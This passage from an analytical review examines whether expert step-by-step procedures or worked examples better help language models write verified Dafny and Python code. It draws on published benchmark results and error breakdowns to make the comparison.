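Those models are now old, and most of the datasets in the researchers' own tests called for short or multiple-choice answers, so the results are weak evidence about writing programs. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) made a similar comparison on three non-reasoning models of about the same age. Chain of thought added 54 to 68 points on two mathematics benchmarks and 0 to 4.6 points on two sets of mostly factual questions.

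Kurtulush also included HumanEval, the Python benchmark that Chen and colleagues built for Codex. There the effect was +23.2 points for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, +9.1 for a Llama model with 8 billion and −28.7 for a Qwen model with 7 billion. These results are hard to interpret. When answering directly, the large Qwen model solved only 62.2% of the problems and the small one 74.4%, although larger models usually do better. Direct answers also had a limit of 256 tokens, against 2,048 with chain of thought, so the limit or the output format may account for some of the differences.

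Another experiment by Sprague and colleagues is more relevant to procedures. Models first wrote a formal plan for a problem, which for mathematics was a Python program. They then answered immediately, worked through the plan step by step, or had an external tool run it. On many datasets, answering immediately after writing the plan gave only a small part of the gain. Working through the plan gave much more, and the external tool was usually best. These plans were specific to each problem, so they contained more help than an expert's general procedure would. Also, when someone asks for a Dafny method, the model only has to write the program, not work out its output, so the benefit of tracking intermediate results may not carry over.

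### Knowing what to write and how to write it

The third premise can fail even when the model understands the step. A model may know perfectly well that the smallest element must occur in the array. In Python it would write `any(m == x for x in a)`. Dafny needs this:

```dafny
ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && m == a[j]
```

The instruction "Write the postconditions" helps a model that would otherwise forget them, but not one that can't write the notation. Instructions taken from an expert are likely to leave out how to carry out a step, if programmers are like the surgeons who explained how to do an action only 13% of the time.

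This was probably the weakest premise for GPT-4, since most of its failed outputs on the plain description had parse errors. The gap has since narrowed, at least for Dafny, which newer models annotate with few failures. It may still be wide for languages with even less public code.

### What the model would have done anyway

Instructions can't add a behavior the model already has. Sprague and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers were already training their models to use chain of thought, so ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out their reasoning on such problems by default. Reasoning models do this even more.

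Because of Dafny's syntax, a model that writes a file from top to bottom follows most of the expert's order even without instructions. But it can still skip a step, as GPT-4 often did with postconditions.

So the fourth premise can be true of one step and false of another. An easy check is to run the plain request on a few dozen problems and see which steps are missing from the output, since those are the ones worth writing down.

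### The case for worked examples

The rival argument starts from the weak point in the third premise. It assumes that the model mainly needs help with format, placement and idiom, and that a finished method shows these better than a description can. The ten lines of `HasZero` show where an `ensures` clause goes, how to write `exists`, and that an invariant goes between the loop's heading and its body. The argument also assumes that the model picks up these features and ignores details specific to the example's problem.

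Researchers have disputed what models learn from examples since Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave 12 models examples with random answers. The tasks were classification and multiple choice, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to generate the label. The models seemed to learn what the inputs looked like, which answers were allowed and how to lay them out, while the correctness of the example answers seemed to matter much less.

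Later work found that this depends on the task and the model. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) looked at 17 datasets one by one instead of averaging them, and found that entirely wrong labels lowered one model's score by about 80 points on a hate-speech dataset. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that random labels hurt performance on almost all datasets when the examples were chosen for their similarity to the question, which is how retrieval usually chooses them.

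The effect of examples also depends on the model's size. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed every label in the examples. Small models' answers changed little, while a large OpenAI model followed the reversed labels and its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Models trained to follow instructions were less likely to follow the reversed labels. Small models still seem to ignore such reversals. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters never learned the inverted meaning in thousands of predictions.

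It isn't obvious how this applies to code. A label is one word from a short list, but the answer in a Dafny example is a whole method, which can have the wrong algorithm and still show valid syntax. If format is most of what the model needs, such an example should still help. *Are Human-generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-context Learning?* (2023) gives a hint of this. A model wrote its own examples for HumanEval, and it made little difference whether they were correct.

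*What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested code generation more directly by giving models five retrieved examples on two kinds of task. On LeetCode, a set of self-contained programming puzzles, solved examples of similar problems didn't help. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 55.3% of the Python puzzles without examples and between 52.5% and 56.6% with them, depending on the retrieval method. On functions from real software projects, snippets from the same project raised the model's score from 15.2% to 36.8%, while random snippets raised it only to 16.8%.

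Part of that gain came from information about the project rather than from worked examples. The better retrieval methods found more than half of the unit tests for the requested functions, so the prompt often showed what the function should return. In one case the model had left the prefix `urn:xmpp:caps#` off a string, and a retrieved test showed that it was needed. But a simpler method, which matched words and found only 2.4% of those tests, still reached 26.7%. Names of helper functions and of the modules that contain them also helped. The model could not have inferred these project details, whereas on LeetCode it could already use the language and was given the full problem. Dafny was more like the software projects for GPT-4, but it is probably becoming more like LeetCode for current models.

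If examples mostly convey format, a few should be enough. *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), which studied a language for blockchain programs called Solidity, found that every model did best with two examples. But the examples were very long, so a third may have hurt performance by making the prompt longer.

Examples may also make the wording of instructions matter less. *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) compared differently worded instructions for having a model summarise code changes. The best and worst wordings differed by 1.26 points on a text-similarity score when the prompt had no examples, and by 0.38 points when it had 16. If the same holds for Dafny, an expert's steps will look more useful in a prompt without examples than in one with them.

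### When the model copies too much

The main objection to examples is that a model may copy features that don't fit the new problem. In *Solution or Skeleton?*, Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested this by placing one function above a HumanEval problem and having open code models continue the file. When the body of that function was only a placeholder, such as `raise NotImplementedError`, the typical model began its own function with the same placeholder on 93% to 98% of problems, depending on the placeholder. When the function above was complete, the typical model used a placeholder of any kind on only 3% of problems.

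The effect was smaller in real files from GitHub, where an unfinished function earlier in the file raised the rate of wrong placeholders from 0.5% to 7.1%. The effect disappeared when the models answered freely in a chat format, which is how most people now request code. The experiment is therefore a serious warning about tools that complete a file in an editor, but a much weaker one about chat prompts with labelled examples.

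Mistakes can spread in a similar way. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) found that when the surrounding code contained a certain type of error, the model was 7 to 200 times as likely to make the same type. Some of that increase could be because some files are more prone to particular errors, so the figures don't measure copying alone.

Copying also occurs in chat prompts, but less predictably. Li, Chen and colleagues saw models copy a retrieved function because it had the same name as the requested function, even though it did something different. On LeetCode, however, programs written with retrieved solutions were no more similar to those solutions than programs written without them. A model seems most likely to copy an example that looks like an answer to the request.

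### The errors each argument predicts

The two arguments predict different errors, so a study that sorts its failures by type can help to tell them apart. For Dafny, the predictions might be:

| Error in the generated method | Effect of steps | Effect of examples |
|---|---|---|
| `ensures` clause inside the braces | Little change, unless a step gives the rule | Fewer |
| Postconditions that describe a faulty body | Fewer | Little change |
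| Invariants too weak to prove the postconditions | Fewer | Fewer, mainly for loops like those in the examples |
| Wrong postcondition, with a body to match | More | Little change |
| Precondition wrongly left out or added, as in the examples | Little change | More |

The increase in the fourth row follows from the second premise. Suppose the model writes `m >= a[j]` instead of `m <= a[j]` in the postcondition of `FindSmallest`. If it then derives the body and invariants from that postcondition, the body will find the largest element, the invariants will agree, and the verifier will accept the method. If the model had written the body directly from the problem description, the body would not have matched the postcondition, and the verifier would have rejected the method.

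Examples can lead a model to write too few preconditions or too many. `HasZero` has none, so a model that imitates it may leave out `requires a.Length > 0`, and `FindSmallest` will fail to verify. If every example requires a non-empty array, the model may add that requirement where it isn't needed. The resulting method still verifies, so a study that counts only verified methods would score it as a success, as it would the method that returns the largest element.

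## Evidence from ordinary code generation

Most experiments in which steps precede the code have used Python, which models already write well. Parse errors, the main problem with GPT-4's Dafny code, matter little in Python, so these experiments test more directly whether working through a problem in order helps. Plans helped models from 2022 and 2023. In later studies, a stronger model than the one writing the code often wrote the steps, which makes the gains much harder to interpret.

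### Plans, program structures and goals

Self-planning, which Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*, takes two calls. The prompt for the first call contains eight worked examples, each pairing a programming problem with a plan that the researchers wrote by hand. The new problem comes last, and the model continues with a plan for it. The second call contains only the problem and the new plan, and the model writes the program. For the smallest-element problem, a plan might look like this (an illustration, like the two below):

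```text
1. Take the first element as the smallest so far.
2. Loop through the remaining elements.
3. If an element is smaller, make it the smallest so far.
4. Return the smallest so far.
```

Jiang and colleagues kept their plans short. Each step starts with a verb and covers one easy sub-task, such as "check if a number is prime", without explaining how to do it.

*Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (2023) restricts the form of the steps. Any program can be built from sequences, branches and loops, so the steps use only those three structures, nested where necessary:

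```text
1. Set the smallest so far to the first element.
2. For each remaining element:
3.     If it is less than the smallest so far:
4.         Replace the smallest so far with it.
5. Return the smallest so far.
```

This is almost Python. It is also a few-shot method, since the model sees worked examples of such steps before it writes its own.

Chain of Grounded Objectives, from Yeo, Hwang and Ma (2025), drops both the steps and the examples. The instruction in the first call is just "Write objectives to solve the problem", and the second call adds the resulting list to the problem description. For the smallest element, the list might be:

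```text
- The result should be an element of the list.
- No element of the list should be smaller than the result.
```

Yeo and colleagues argue that step-by-step explanations suit human readers but complicate easy tasks and use up tokens. Goals resemble the comments in ordinary code, which are common in training data, and they leave the model free to choose a method.

That argument applies to writing out the solution in English, but not to expert procedures. The four-step plan above is part of a solution because it fits only one problem. The procedure in all three methods is much less detailed, since it only involves writing something in English and then writing the code. The two goals are the postconditions of `FindSmallest` in plain words, and a Dafny expert also decides on the postconditions before writing the body.

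### What plans added to worked examples

Jiang and colleagues tested self-planning on code-davinci-002, an OpenAI code model. They used HumanEval and MBPP, a collection of short, basic Python problems, and scored the programs a second time on versions with over 100 additional tests per problem. All the prompts with examples used the same eight problems, which makes the comparison unusually clean for its time (figures are pass@1, in percent):

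| Prompt | HumanEval | HumanEval, more tests | MBPP | MBPP, more tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 48.1 | 37.2 | 49.8 | 37.7 |
| Examples of finished code | 52.6 | 44.2 | 53.5 | 38.2 |
| Examples of detailed comments, then code | 53.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 39.6 |
| Examples of plans, then code | 60.3 | 46.2 | 55.7 | 41.9 |
| Plan derived from the reference solution | 74.4 | 57.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |

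The relative improvement of up to 25.4% in the abstract is over the prompt with no examples. Over plain few-shot prompting, the gain on HumanEval was 7.7 points, or 12 of 156 problems (the researchers excluded the eight used in the prompt). With the additional tests, the gain fell to 2 points, or three problems. On MBPP, the gain was 2.2 points with the original tests and 3.7 with the additional ones.

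The last row has the largest gain, but that gain has the least to do with planning. The model that wrote those plans was given the reference solution, so the plans revealed part of the answer, much like the detailed problem descriptions of Zi and colleagues. Correct implementation steps are useful, but they are hard to get without already having the program.

Jiang and colleagues also tried "Let's think step by step" with no examples. In a single call this scored only 18.0% on HumanEval. In two calls, with the reasoning first and the code second, it scored 50.6%, so the single-call result probably says more about the output format than about reasoning. The two-call version completes a rough grid of the kind described earlier:

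| | No examples | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Code directly** | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| **Reasoning or a plan first** | 50.6 | 60.3 |

The interaction is (60.3 − 52.6) − (50.6 − 48.1) = +5.2 points, which I would treat as only weak evidence that examples and planning reinforce each other. The standard error is about 8 points, assuming independent errors and 156 problems per cell. The examples in the bottom right cell also contain plans instead of the code used in the top right cell.

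Plans helped most on harder problems. Self-planning raised the score from 31.1% to 50.2% on the third of HumanEval that Jiang and colleagues rated hardest, and from 65.2% to 71.2% on the easiest group. But the advantage nearly disappeared when the model had ten attempts at each problem, with 76.3% solved using a plan and 75.0% without one. The researchers generated all ten programs from the same plan, so a bad plan could spoil every attempt.

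### Goals compared with steps

Yeo and colleagues ran their goals against several rivals on Meta's Llama 3 models and GPT-3.5. One rival follows the stages of a software project: the model writes requirements, then pseudocode, then the program, in three calls. Of everything in these experiments, it is the closest to a developer's procedure. The HumanEval scores were:

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
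|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 54.4 | 76.9 | 71.6 |
| Three finished solutions as examples | 45.4 | 74.4 | 64.6 |
| "Think step by step" | 59.8 | 79.3 | 72.0 |
| Plan first | 60.1 | 79.5 | 72.7 |
| Requirements, then pseudocode | 52.4 | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| Goals first | 62.4 | 80.3 | 74.6 |

On HumanEval, goals beat few-shot prompting by 17 points with the smallest model. More than half of that gap arose because the examples lowered the score to 9 points below that of the plain request. On MBPP, the same model scored 53.5% with no examples, 64.8% with three, and 68.1% with goals, which reduced the lead over few-shot prompting to 3.3 points. The gain over few-shot prompting therefore depends heavily on whether the examples suited the benchmark. One possible reason is that HumanEval descriptions usually include sample calls already, while MBPP descriptions are often a single sentence.

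The evidence that goals work better than plans is weak. A lead of 2.3 points on HumanEval is about four problems, and the lead on MBPP with the smallest model was 0.2 points. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest-style problems, plans beat goals with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (30.0% to 28.0%), but goals beat plans with the 70-billion version (49.0% to 48.3%) and GPT-3.5 (40.8% to 38.3%). It is safer to conclude that goals did about as well as plans while using fewer tokens and no worked examples.

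The developer's procedure made the 8-billion-parameter model worse on all four basic benchmarks but improved the 70-billion-parameter model on all four. This is consistent with the earlier calculation of how errors compound.

Plans did not always help most on hard problems either. On the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, plans lowered GPT-3.5's score from 20.0% to 16.7%, while goals raised it to 24.4%. These scores are consistent with a set of 90 problems, which would mean GPT-3.5 solved three fewer problems with plans and four more with goals.

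### Models too small to write useful steps

A model benefits from following its own plans only if it can write good ones. Jiang and colleagues found that when code-cushman-001, which has 13 billion parameters, followed its own plans, its HumanEval score fell from 34.0% to 30.1%. With plans from the larger code-davinci-002, its score rose to 44.9%.

In *Chain-of-Thought in Neural Code Generation*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had ten code models with between 220 million and 6 or 7 billion parameters write their own steps, using several prompts designed for larger models. The results were uneven. On HumanEval, self-planning raised the score of the 6-billion-parameter CodeT5+ from 26.2% to 34.2% but did not help the 220-million-parameter version. Structured steps lowered the smaller model's score from 12.2% to 11.6%, a difference of one problem.

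Averaged across the ten models, the HumanEval score was 19.9% with no steps and 22.7% with each of "think step by step", self-planning and structured steps. The hand-made examples and careful format therefore added nothing, on average, to what one generic sentence achieved. On OpenEval, a set of 178 problems that the researchers collected, the differences were small but favored the more elaborate prompts. The average score was 14.2% with no steps, 17.5% with "think step by step", 18.1% with self-planning and 18.6% with structured steps.

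The models' steps were often wrong. Yang and colleagues measured how consistent the steps' meaning was with the correct code. On HumanEval, the smallest CodeGen model scored 0.6% and GPT-4 97%.

Their remedy was COTTON, a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model trained on 9,264 problems with matching steps. They used GPT-3.5 agents to help build and clean this training set. Steps from COTTON improved all ten models on both benchmarks and raised the averages to 30.7% on HumanEval and 23.7% on OpenEval. The small models could evidently follow steps but mostly couldn't produce them, so they failed the third premise, that a model has to be able to carry out each step.

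### Steps written by a stronger model

The broadest comparison is in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four Qwen coding models, with 7, 30, 32 and 480 billion parameters, along with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5. The six Python benchmarks were HumanEval, MBPP, OpenEval, CodeHarmony, MHPP (210 hand-made problems with long descriptions) and BigCodeBench, whose tasks require calls to many software libraries.

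Each model wrote code under five conditions: from the description alone, after "Let's think step by step", from a plan, from structured steps, and from a long piece of reasoning. Only the second condition had the tested model do its own reasoning. GPT-5-Mini, prompted with three worked examples, wrote all the plans and structured steps, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long reasoning. No condition included finished solutions as examples, so the study can't compare steps with plain few-shot prompting.

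#### A measure of what reasoning adds

Jin and colleagues frame the question with a quantity from information theory, conditional mutual information:

$$I(Y;C\mid X) = H(Y\mid X) - H(Y\mid X,C)$$

Here *X* is the problem description, *C* is the reasoning text, and *Y* is the correct code. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose the description leaves four equally likely programs, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If a plan narrows them to two, it has supplied 1 bit, and 1 bit remains.

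It is a nice way to think about a plan, but it explains less than it seems to. Jin and colleagues never computed the quantity and used pass@1 and token counts as stand-ins. Their upper limit for it is the number of reasoning tokens times log₂ of the vocabulary size. For 400 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 6,600 bits, which is too loose to rule out much.

GPT-5-Mini wrote its plans from the descriptions alone. An ideal reader with the same knowledge could have worked out everything in them, so the plans would give that reader no new information about the correct code. Information in this strict sense also can't be negative, so it can't explain why bad reasoning lowers scores, although Jin and colleagues use the framework for that purpose. Real models benefit from a good plan because it gives them the results of work they would otherwise have to do, possibly using knowledge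 they lack, and they do worse when they follow a bad one. Computation and knowledge seem to explain these effects better than information does.

#### One benchmark supplies most of the gain

The abstract reports that structured methods, meaning plans and structured steps, improved pass@1 by 5–12% on average. Averaging the individual benchmark scores gives a smaller gain in percentage points, and most of it comes from MHPP:

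| Condition | All six benchmarks | Without MHPP |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 53.8 | 56.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 52.0 | 54.4 |
| Plan from GPT-5-Mini | 57.7 | 57.9 |
| Structured steps from GPT-5-Mini | 56.6 | 56.9 |
| Reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 58.5 | 59.5 |

(The paper's own average for the description alone is 54.1, because it swaps that average with the next one for two of the models.)

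On MHPP, plans raised every model's score by at least 10 points, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 8.6% to 37.1%. On the other five benchmarks, plans added about 1 point on average and structured steps added 0.1. The 0.1-point gain depends on GPT-3.5, which rose from 68.3% to 90.2% on HumanEval with structured steps. Without GPT-3.5, structured steps lowered the average on those five benchmarks by 1 point.

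BigCodeBench has the most striking reversals:

| Model | Description only | "Step by step" | Plan | Structured steps | DeepSeek-R1 reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 18.24 | 14.86 | 20.27 | 16.89 | 28.38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 29.73 | 31.08 | 29.05 | 22.97 | 29.73 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 31.76 | 14.19 | 29.05 | 22.30 | 30.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 31.76 | 14.19 | 30.41 | 25.68 | 34.46 |
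| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.22 | 19.59 | 22.97 | 22.97 | 29.73 |
| GPT-5 | 29.05 | 31.08 | 29.73 | 24.32 | 32.43 |

Structured steps hurt five of the six models, while plans helped three and hurt three. The 7-billion-parameter model did best with a plan, followed by no steps, structured steps, and "Let's think step by step". The paper describes BigCodeBench as about 1,140 problems, but the scores fit a set of 148. If so, the model solved 30, 27, 25 and 22 problems respectively, and the differences between neighbouring results are too small to mean much.

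The drop with structured steps is harder to dismiss for the three larger Qwen models, which lost 6 to 9 points. A plausible explanation is that the steps describe control flow (sequences, branches and loops), while the main difficulty in these tasks is choosing the right library function and passing it the right arguments.

The fall to 14.19% under "Let's think step by step" is weak evidence that reasoning itself lowered the score. Both Qwen3 models have exactly that score, and both also have exactly 85.98% on HumanEval under the same prompt. These matches could be coincidence, but a formatting problem or a copying error in the table would also explain them.

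#### Who wrote the steps, and who used them

Jin and colleagues then kept the structured template but changed which model wrote the steps. With steps from GPT-5-Mini, the six models' average over a set of HumanEval problems in 12 programming languages rose by 4.7 points. With steps from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, it fell by 2.8 points, below what the models achieved with no steps. The weaker model's steps were also shorter, averaging 150 tokens against 380, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the steps' quality, but it does show that the template alone can't explain the results.

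Much of the other models' gain elsewhere in the study may therefore come from GPT-5-Mini's ability. A developer with access to GPT-5-Mini could have it write the program, but the results are still useful for someone who wants a strong model to plan and a cheap one to code.

GPT-5 gained little from plans and structured steps supplied by a weaker model in the same family. Its Python average rose by 1.2 points with plans and 0.2 with structured steps, but its average across the 12 languages fell from 85.5% to 83.5% with plans and 84.1% with structured steps. On the same multilingual problems, GPT-3.5 rose from 55.2% to 71.2% with plans.

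Plans also seemed to help more in statically typed languages such as Java, where the compiler checks the type of each value before the program runs. Averaged over the models, they added about 7 points in these languages and 4.5 in dynamically typed ones such as JavaScript. Dafny is statically typed, but this result probably doesn't support any predictions about proofs.

Giving a model good steps didn't guarantee working code. Jin and colleagues inspected 174 cases in which two models of different sizes received the same structured steps and only one succeeded. The larger model succeeded in about two-thirds of them. The most common errors, 107 of the 174, involved types, array positions or edge cases. In another 37, the reasoning was sound but the code didn't match it. In one of these, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model used `math.gcd` to simplify a fraction but didn't import `math`, while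 the smaller model wrote simpler code that ran. A step as general as "divide by the greatest common divisor" doesn't help prevent that kind of mistake.

### Crossing the ingredients

The factorial experiment by Khojah and colleagues comes closest to separating the effects of a prompt's components. They tested every combination of five components on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral: input-output examples, an instruction to think carefully, an expert role, the function's signature, and a list of packages. Some components changed the results significantly, but adding more did not reliably produce better code, and there was a trade-off between correctness and code quality.

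This is good evidence against combining every known technique in one prompt. It is weaker evidence about whether experts' steps help, because the prompts contained neither a procedure nor proper worked examples. No experiment on ordinary code has yet tested procedures and worked examples both separately and together.

*StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026) is a newer comparison that covers more models but fewer prompt ingredients. It gave 11 models ten attempts at each problem with chain-of-thought prompting, with structured steps, and with the plain description alone. Neither chain of thought nor structured steps made much difference for eight open models. On LiveCodeBench, for example, they solved 26.4% of problems with the plain description, 27.6% with chain of thought and 26.9% with structured steps.

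For the three closed models, both methods lowered the average on all three benchmarks. The largest drop was on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, where the models solved an average of 48.7% with plain sampling and 40.9% with structured steps. With structured steps, Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 47.2% to 24.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.0% to 52.1%, but GPT-4.1-mini rose from 38.9% to 46.4%. Without Claude, the average is almost the same for both approaches.

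Scoring by ten attempts also favors variety. If reasoning before coding makes a model's programs more alike, it can raise the success rate of a single attempt but lower the chance that at least one of ten succeeds. Jiang and colleagues had seen this pattern in success rates with detailed comments, which raised pass@1 from 48.1% to 53.9% but lowered pass@10 from 75.0% to 68.6%.

Jang and colleagues got better results by rewriting the problem. In their method, a model picks a type of algorithm and retells the task as a story, with an overview, constraints and sample inputs and outputs. When the three closed models wrote their own stories, their average on Codeforces rose from 48.7% to 56.4%. Some of this gain may again come from variety, because the ten attempts drew on five different stories. Three newer models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), with five attempts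 per problem, solved only one to four more problems out of 175 on LiveCodeBench.

Training may work better than prompting for giving a model a developer's habits. CodeThinker (2025) is a model trained on developer-style reasoning about coding problems. This training improved results more than prompting in the same style, which improved them by less than 5%.

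## Evidence from Dafny: worked examples that contain the expert's steps

Python experiments can't show much about a language that rarely appears in models' training data. Misu and colleagues tested step-annotated examples in Dafny with a two-week-old version of GPT-4. Their best prompt tripled the share of problems for which the model wrote a correct, verified method, but it changed so many things at once that we can't tell how much of the gain came from the steps.

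The researchers first tried eight models on 50 problems. GPT-4 wrote verified methods for 16 of them and Google's PaLM-2 for 7. GPT-3.5 produced valid Dafny syntax for only 5 problems, and the other five models never did. The researchers therefore used only GPT-4 and PaLM-2 in the main experiment.

### The three prompts

The problems come from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Misu and colleagues removed those that depend on Python's own libraries or data types and randomly chose 228 of the rest. They solved 50 by hand as worked examples and kept the other 178 for testing.

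The bare prompt gives the model the role of an expert Dafny programmer, a one-sentence problem description and a format for the code. The signature prompt adds the method's signature and three test cases written as assertions. Neither prompt mentions preconditions, postconditions or invariants.

The stepped prompt contains five step-annotated examples. Rewritten for `HasZero`, one of them would look roughly like this:

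```text
Problem: report whether an array contains a zero.

Step 1: the signature.
  method HasZero(a: array<int>) returns (found: bool)
Step 2: the preconditions.
  None. The method works on any array.
Step 3: the postconditions.
  `found` is true if some element is zero and false otherwise.
Step 4: the code, its formal specification and the annotations
that help the solver.
  [the finished method]
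```

The new problem comes after the fifth example, and the model continues with four steps of its own.

The steps follow the researchers' own order of work but leave out the trial and error with the verifier at the end. The model never received the verifier's output. Step 4 also combines writing the formal clauses, the body and the invariants, which is most of the hard work. The examples show finished invariants without explaining how anyone found them.

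Software chose the five examples separately for each problem, in two phases. First, the model was given three problems with their headings and plain-English postconditions, and drafted a heading and postconditions for the new problem. The software then compared this draft with the 50 hand-written methods and picked the five closest, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The researchers searched this way because they had noticed that methods with similar headings and postconditions tend to need similar solutions. This makes the examples useful, but a retrieved method may also contain much of the answer.

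### What the models produced

By raw verification rate, the three prompts look fairly similar for GPT-4. The picture changes once people read the specifications (figures are percentages of the 178 problems):

| Prompt | GPT-4, one attempt | GPT-4, five attempts | GPT-4, after review | PaLM-2, five attempts | PaLM-2, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 32.58 | 58.42 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Signature | 33.14 | 53.37 | 10 | 6.74 | 0.6 |
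| Stepped | 48.31 | 64.04 | 58 | 29.21 | 20 |

With five attempts, the stepped prompt beat the bare prompt by only 10 problems, or 5.6 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. But all the verified methods from the stepped prompt had postconditions, compared with only 54% from the bare prompt and 32% from the signature prompt. The methods without postconditions had vacuous specifications.

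The "after review" columns count only methods with strong postconditions, which capture exactly the results the problem calls for. For GPT-4, the fair comparison is between the reviewed scores, which are 19% for the bare prompt and 58% for the stepped prompt. That 39-point gap is far too large to be chance. The bare prompt's raw score is also 58%, so it is easy to confuse with the stepped prompt's reviewed score.

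Here is what happened to all 178 problems with GPT-4:

| Outcome | Bare | Signature | Stepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, strong postconditions | 34 | 18 | 103 |
| Verified, weak postconditions | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Verified, wrong postconditions | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Verified, no postconditions | 48 | 65 | 0 |
| Not verified | 73 | 80 | 61 |
| No code (the remainder) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In a typical weak postcondition, for a problem about interleaving three sequences, GPT-4 guaranteed the length of the result but not the order of its elements. The wrong postconditions belong to methods that solve a different problem from the one in the prompt. GPT-4 shows no clear increase in these, although an earlier argument gave reason to expect more of them when a model derives the body from its postconditions. PaLM-2 did worse, with 14 wrong specifications among its 52 verified methods.

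The reviewed scores have two weaknesses. The two people who labelled the postconditions had also written the 50 examples, although they worked independently and agreed closely. The totals also cover only one method per problem, so if GPT-4 first produced a method that verified but had no postconditions, a better one from a later attempt may not have counted. That would lower the scores of the bare and signature prompts most.

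GPT-4's parse errors fell from 51 with the bare prompt to 16 with the stepped prompt, while its loop invariant failures rose from 4 to 23 and its postcondition failures from 3 to 13. This is a partial improvement, since more files reached the proof stage. It also fits the prediction that worked examples mostly fix syntax and placement.

Preconditions barely improved. Among GPT-4's verified methods with both preconditions and postconditions, about half had a precondition that the proof didn't need, whichever prompt was used (22 of 41, 11 of 21 and 38 of 74). One of these required an array not to be null, which Dafny guarantees anyway. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the stepped prompt minimised unnecessary preconditions.

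The signature prompt's poor result is puzzling, because headings and tests usually help with ordinary code. The heading may have hurt because it had no `ensures` clause under it, which made a body the most natural thing to write next.

PaLM-2's score of zero also calls for caution, because a formatting quirk could explain it. All 176 of the model's outputs from the bare prompt had parse errors, although it had verified 7 of 50 problems in the pilot.

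### The two missing prompts

The stepped prompt differs from the bare one in at least five ways. It adds solved examples, divides each solution into steps, selects the examples by retrieval, requires an extra call to the model, and describes the assistant as good at preconditions, postconditions and invariants. The researchers also tuned the temperature, which controls the output's randomness, separately for each prompt. They attribute the perfect record on postconditions to the combination of examples and steps, which is reasonable, but they didn't test a prompt with only one of the two.

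The study did not test a prompt with the same five retrieved methods but without the steps, leaving only each problem and its finished code. Every example would still have its `ensures` clauses in the right place, so GPT-4 would probably have written postconditions nearly every time and made fewer syntax errors. A reviewed score near 58% would mean that the step headings added little, while a score of 40% would mean that they added about 18 points beyond the examples.

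The other would give the four steps as instructions, with no solved problems. It would show whether GPT-4 omitted postconditions because it couldn't write them or because nobody had asked for any. A direct instruction might have fixed many of the 48 methods that verified without postconditions under the bare prompt, but it would have been less likely to fix the 65 that failed to compile because of parse or type errors.

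Even so, the error counts don't rule out a large effect from instructions, and only the experiment could settle whether there is one. If the steps had left all 65 compilation failures in place and fixed everything else, GPT-4 would have succeeded on 112 problems, or 63%, which is more than it did with the stepped prompt. That assumption is very optimistic, since many methods would have stopped verifying once they had real postconditions.

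A simpler check would have been to add one sentence to the bare prompt asking for preconditions, postconditions and invariants. I suspect this would have closed much of the gap, and neither the examples nor the expert's order of work would explain any gain from it.

### The cost of writing examples

Two researchers spent 220 hours on the 50 verified examples, or 4.4 hours per example. They started from working Python solutions and could consult Dafny's documentation, books and expert blog posts. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report spending a similar amount of time per program on harder problems. They spent about 300 hours writing 60 verified programs and another 50 resolving disagreements, for a total of 5.8 hours per program. They say they needed the programs as examples for few-shot prompts, but they report no few-shot results.

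Such examples should take much less work to produce now, because a model can draft them and the verifier can reject the bad drafts. Misu and colleagues already published 103 of GPT-4's methods alongside their own 50. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, seven master's students annotated Dafny programs with and without an AI assistant, and had up to 15 minutes per task. They succeeded on 85.7% of tasks with the assistant and 42.1% without it, and the assistant cut their average time from 11.1 minutes to 6.2. The study is tiny and its tasks were fairly simple, but the work of writing examples is no longer a strong argument for using instructions instead.

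### Headings and verifier feedback

Erfan and colleagues repeated the comparison between bare and signature prompts on seven open-weight models, and this time the signature helped. With up to five attempts, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B went from solving 0 of 11 problems to 7, Qwen 3.5-9B from 0 to 8, and Gemma 4-31B from 6 to 7. These problems come from a programming-contest site and have descriptions averaging more than 179 words, so a signature may settle questions that don't arise in one-sentence MBPP problems. The scores are also verification rates, which don't count postconditions, and the signature prompt hurt GPT-4 mainly by reducing the number of postconditions.

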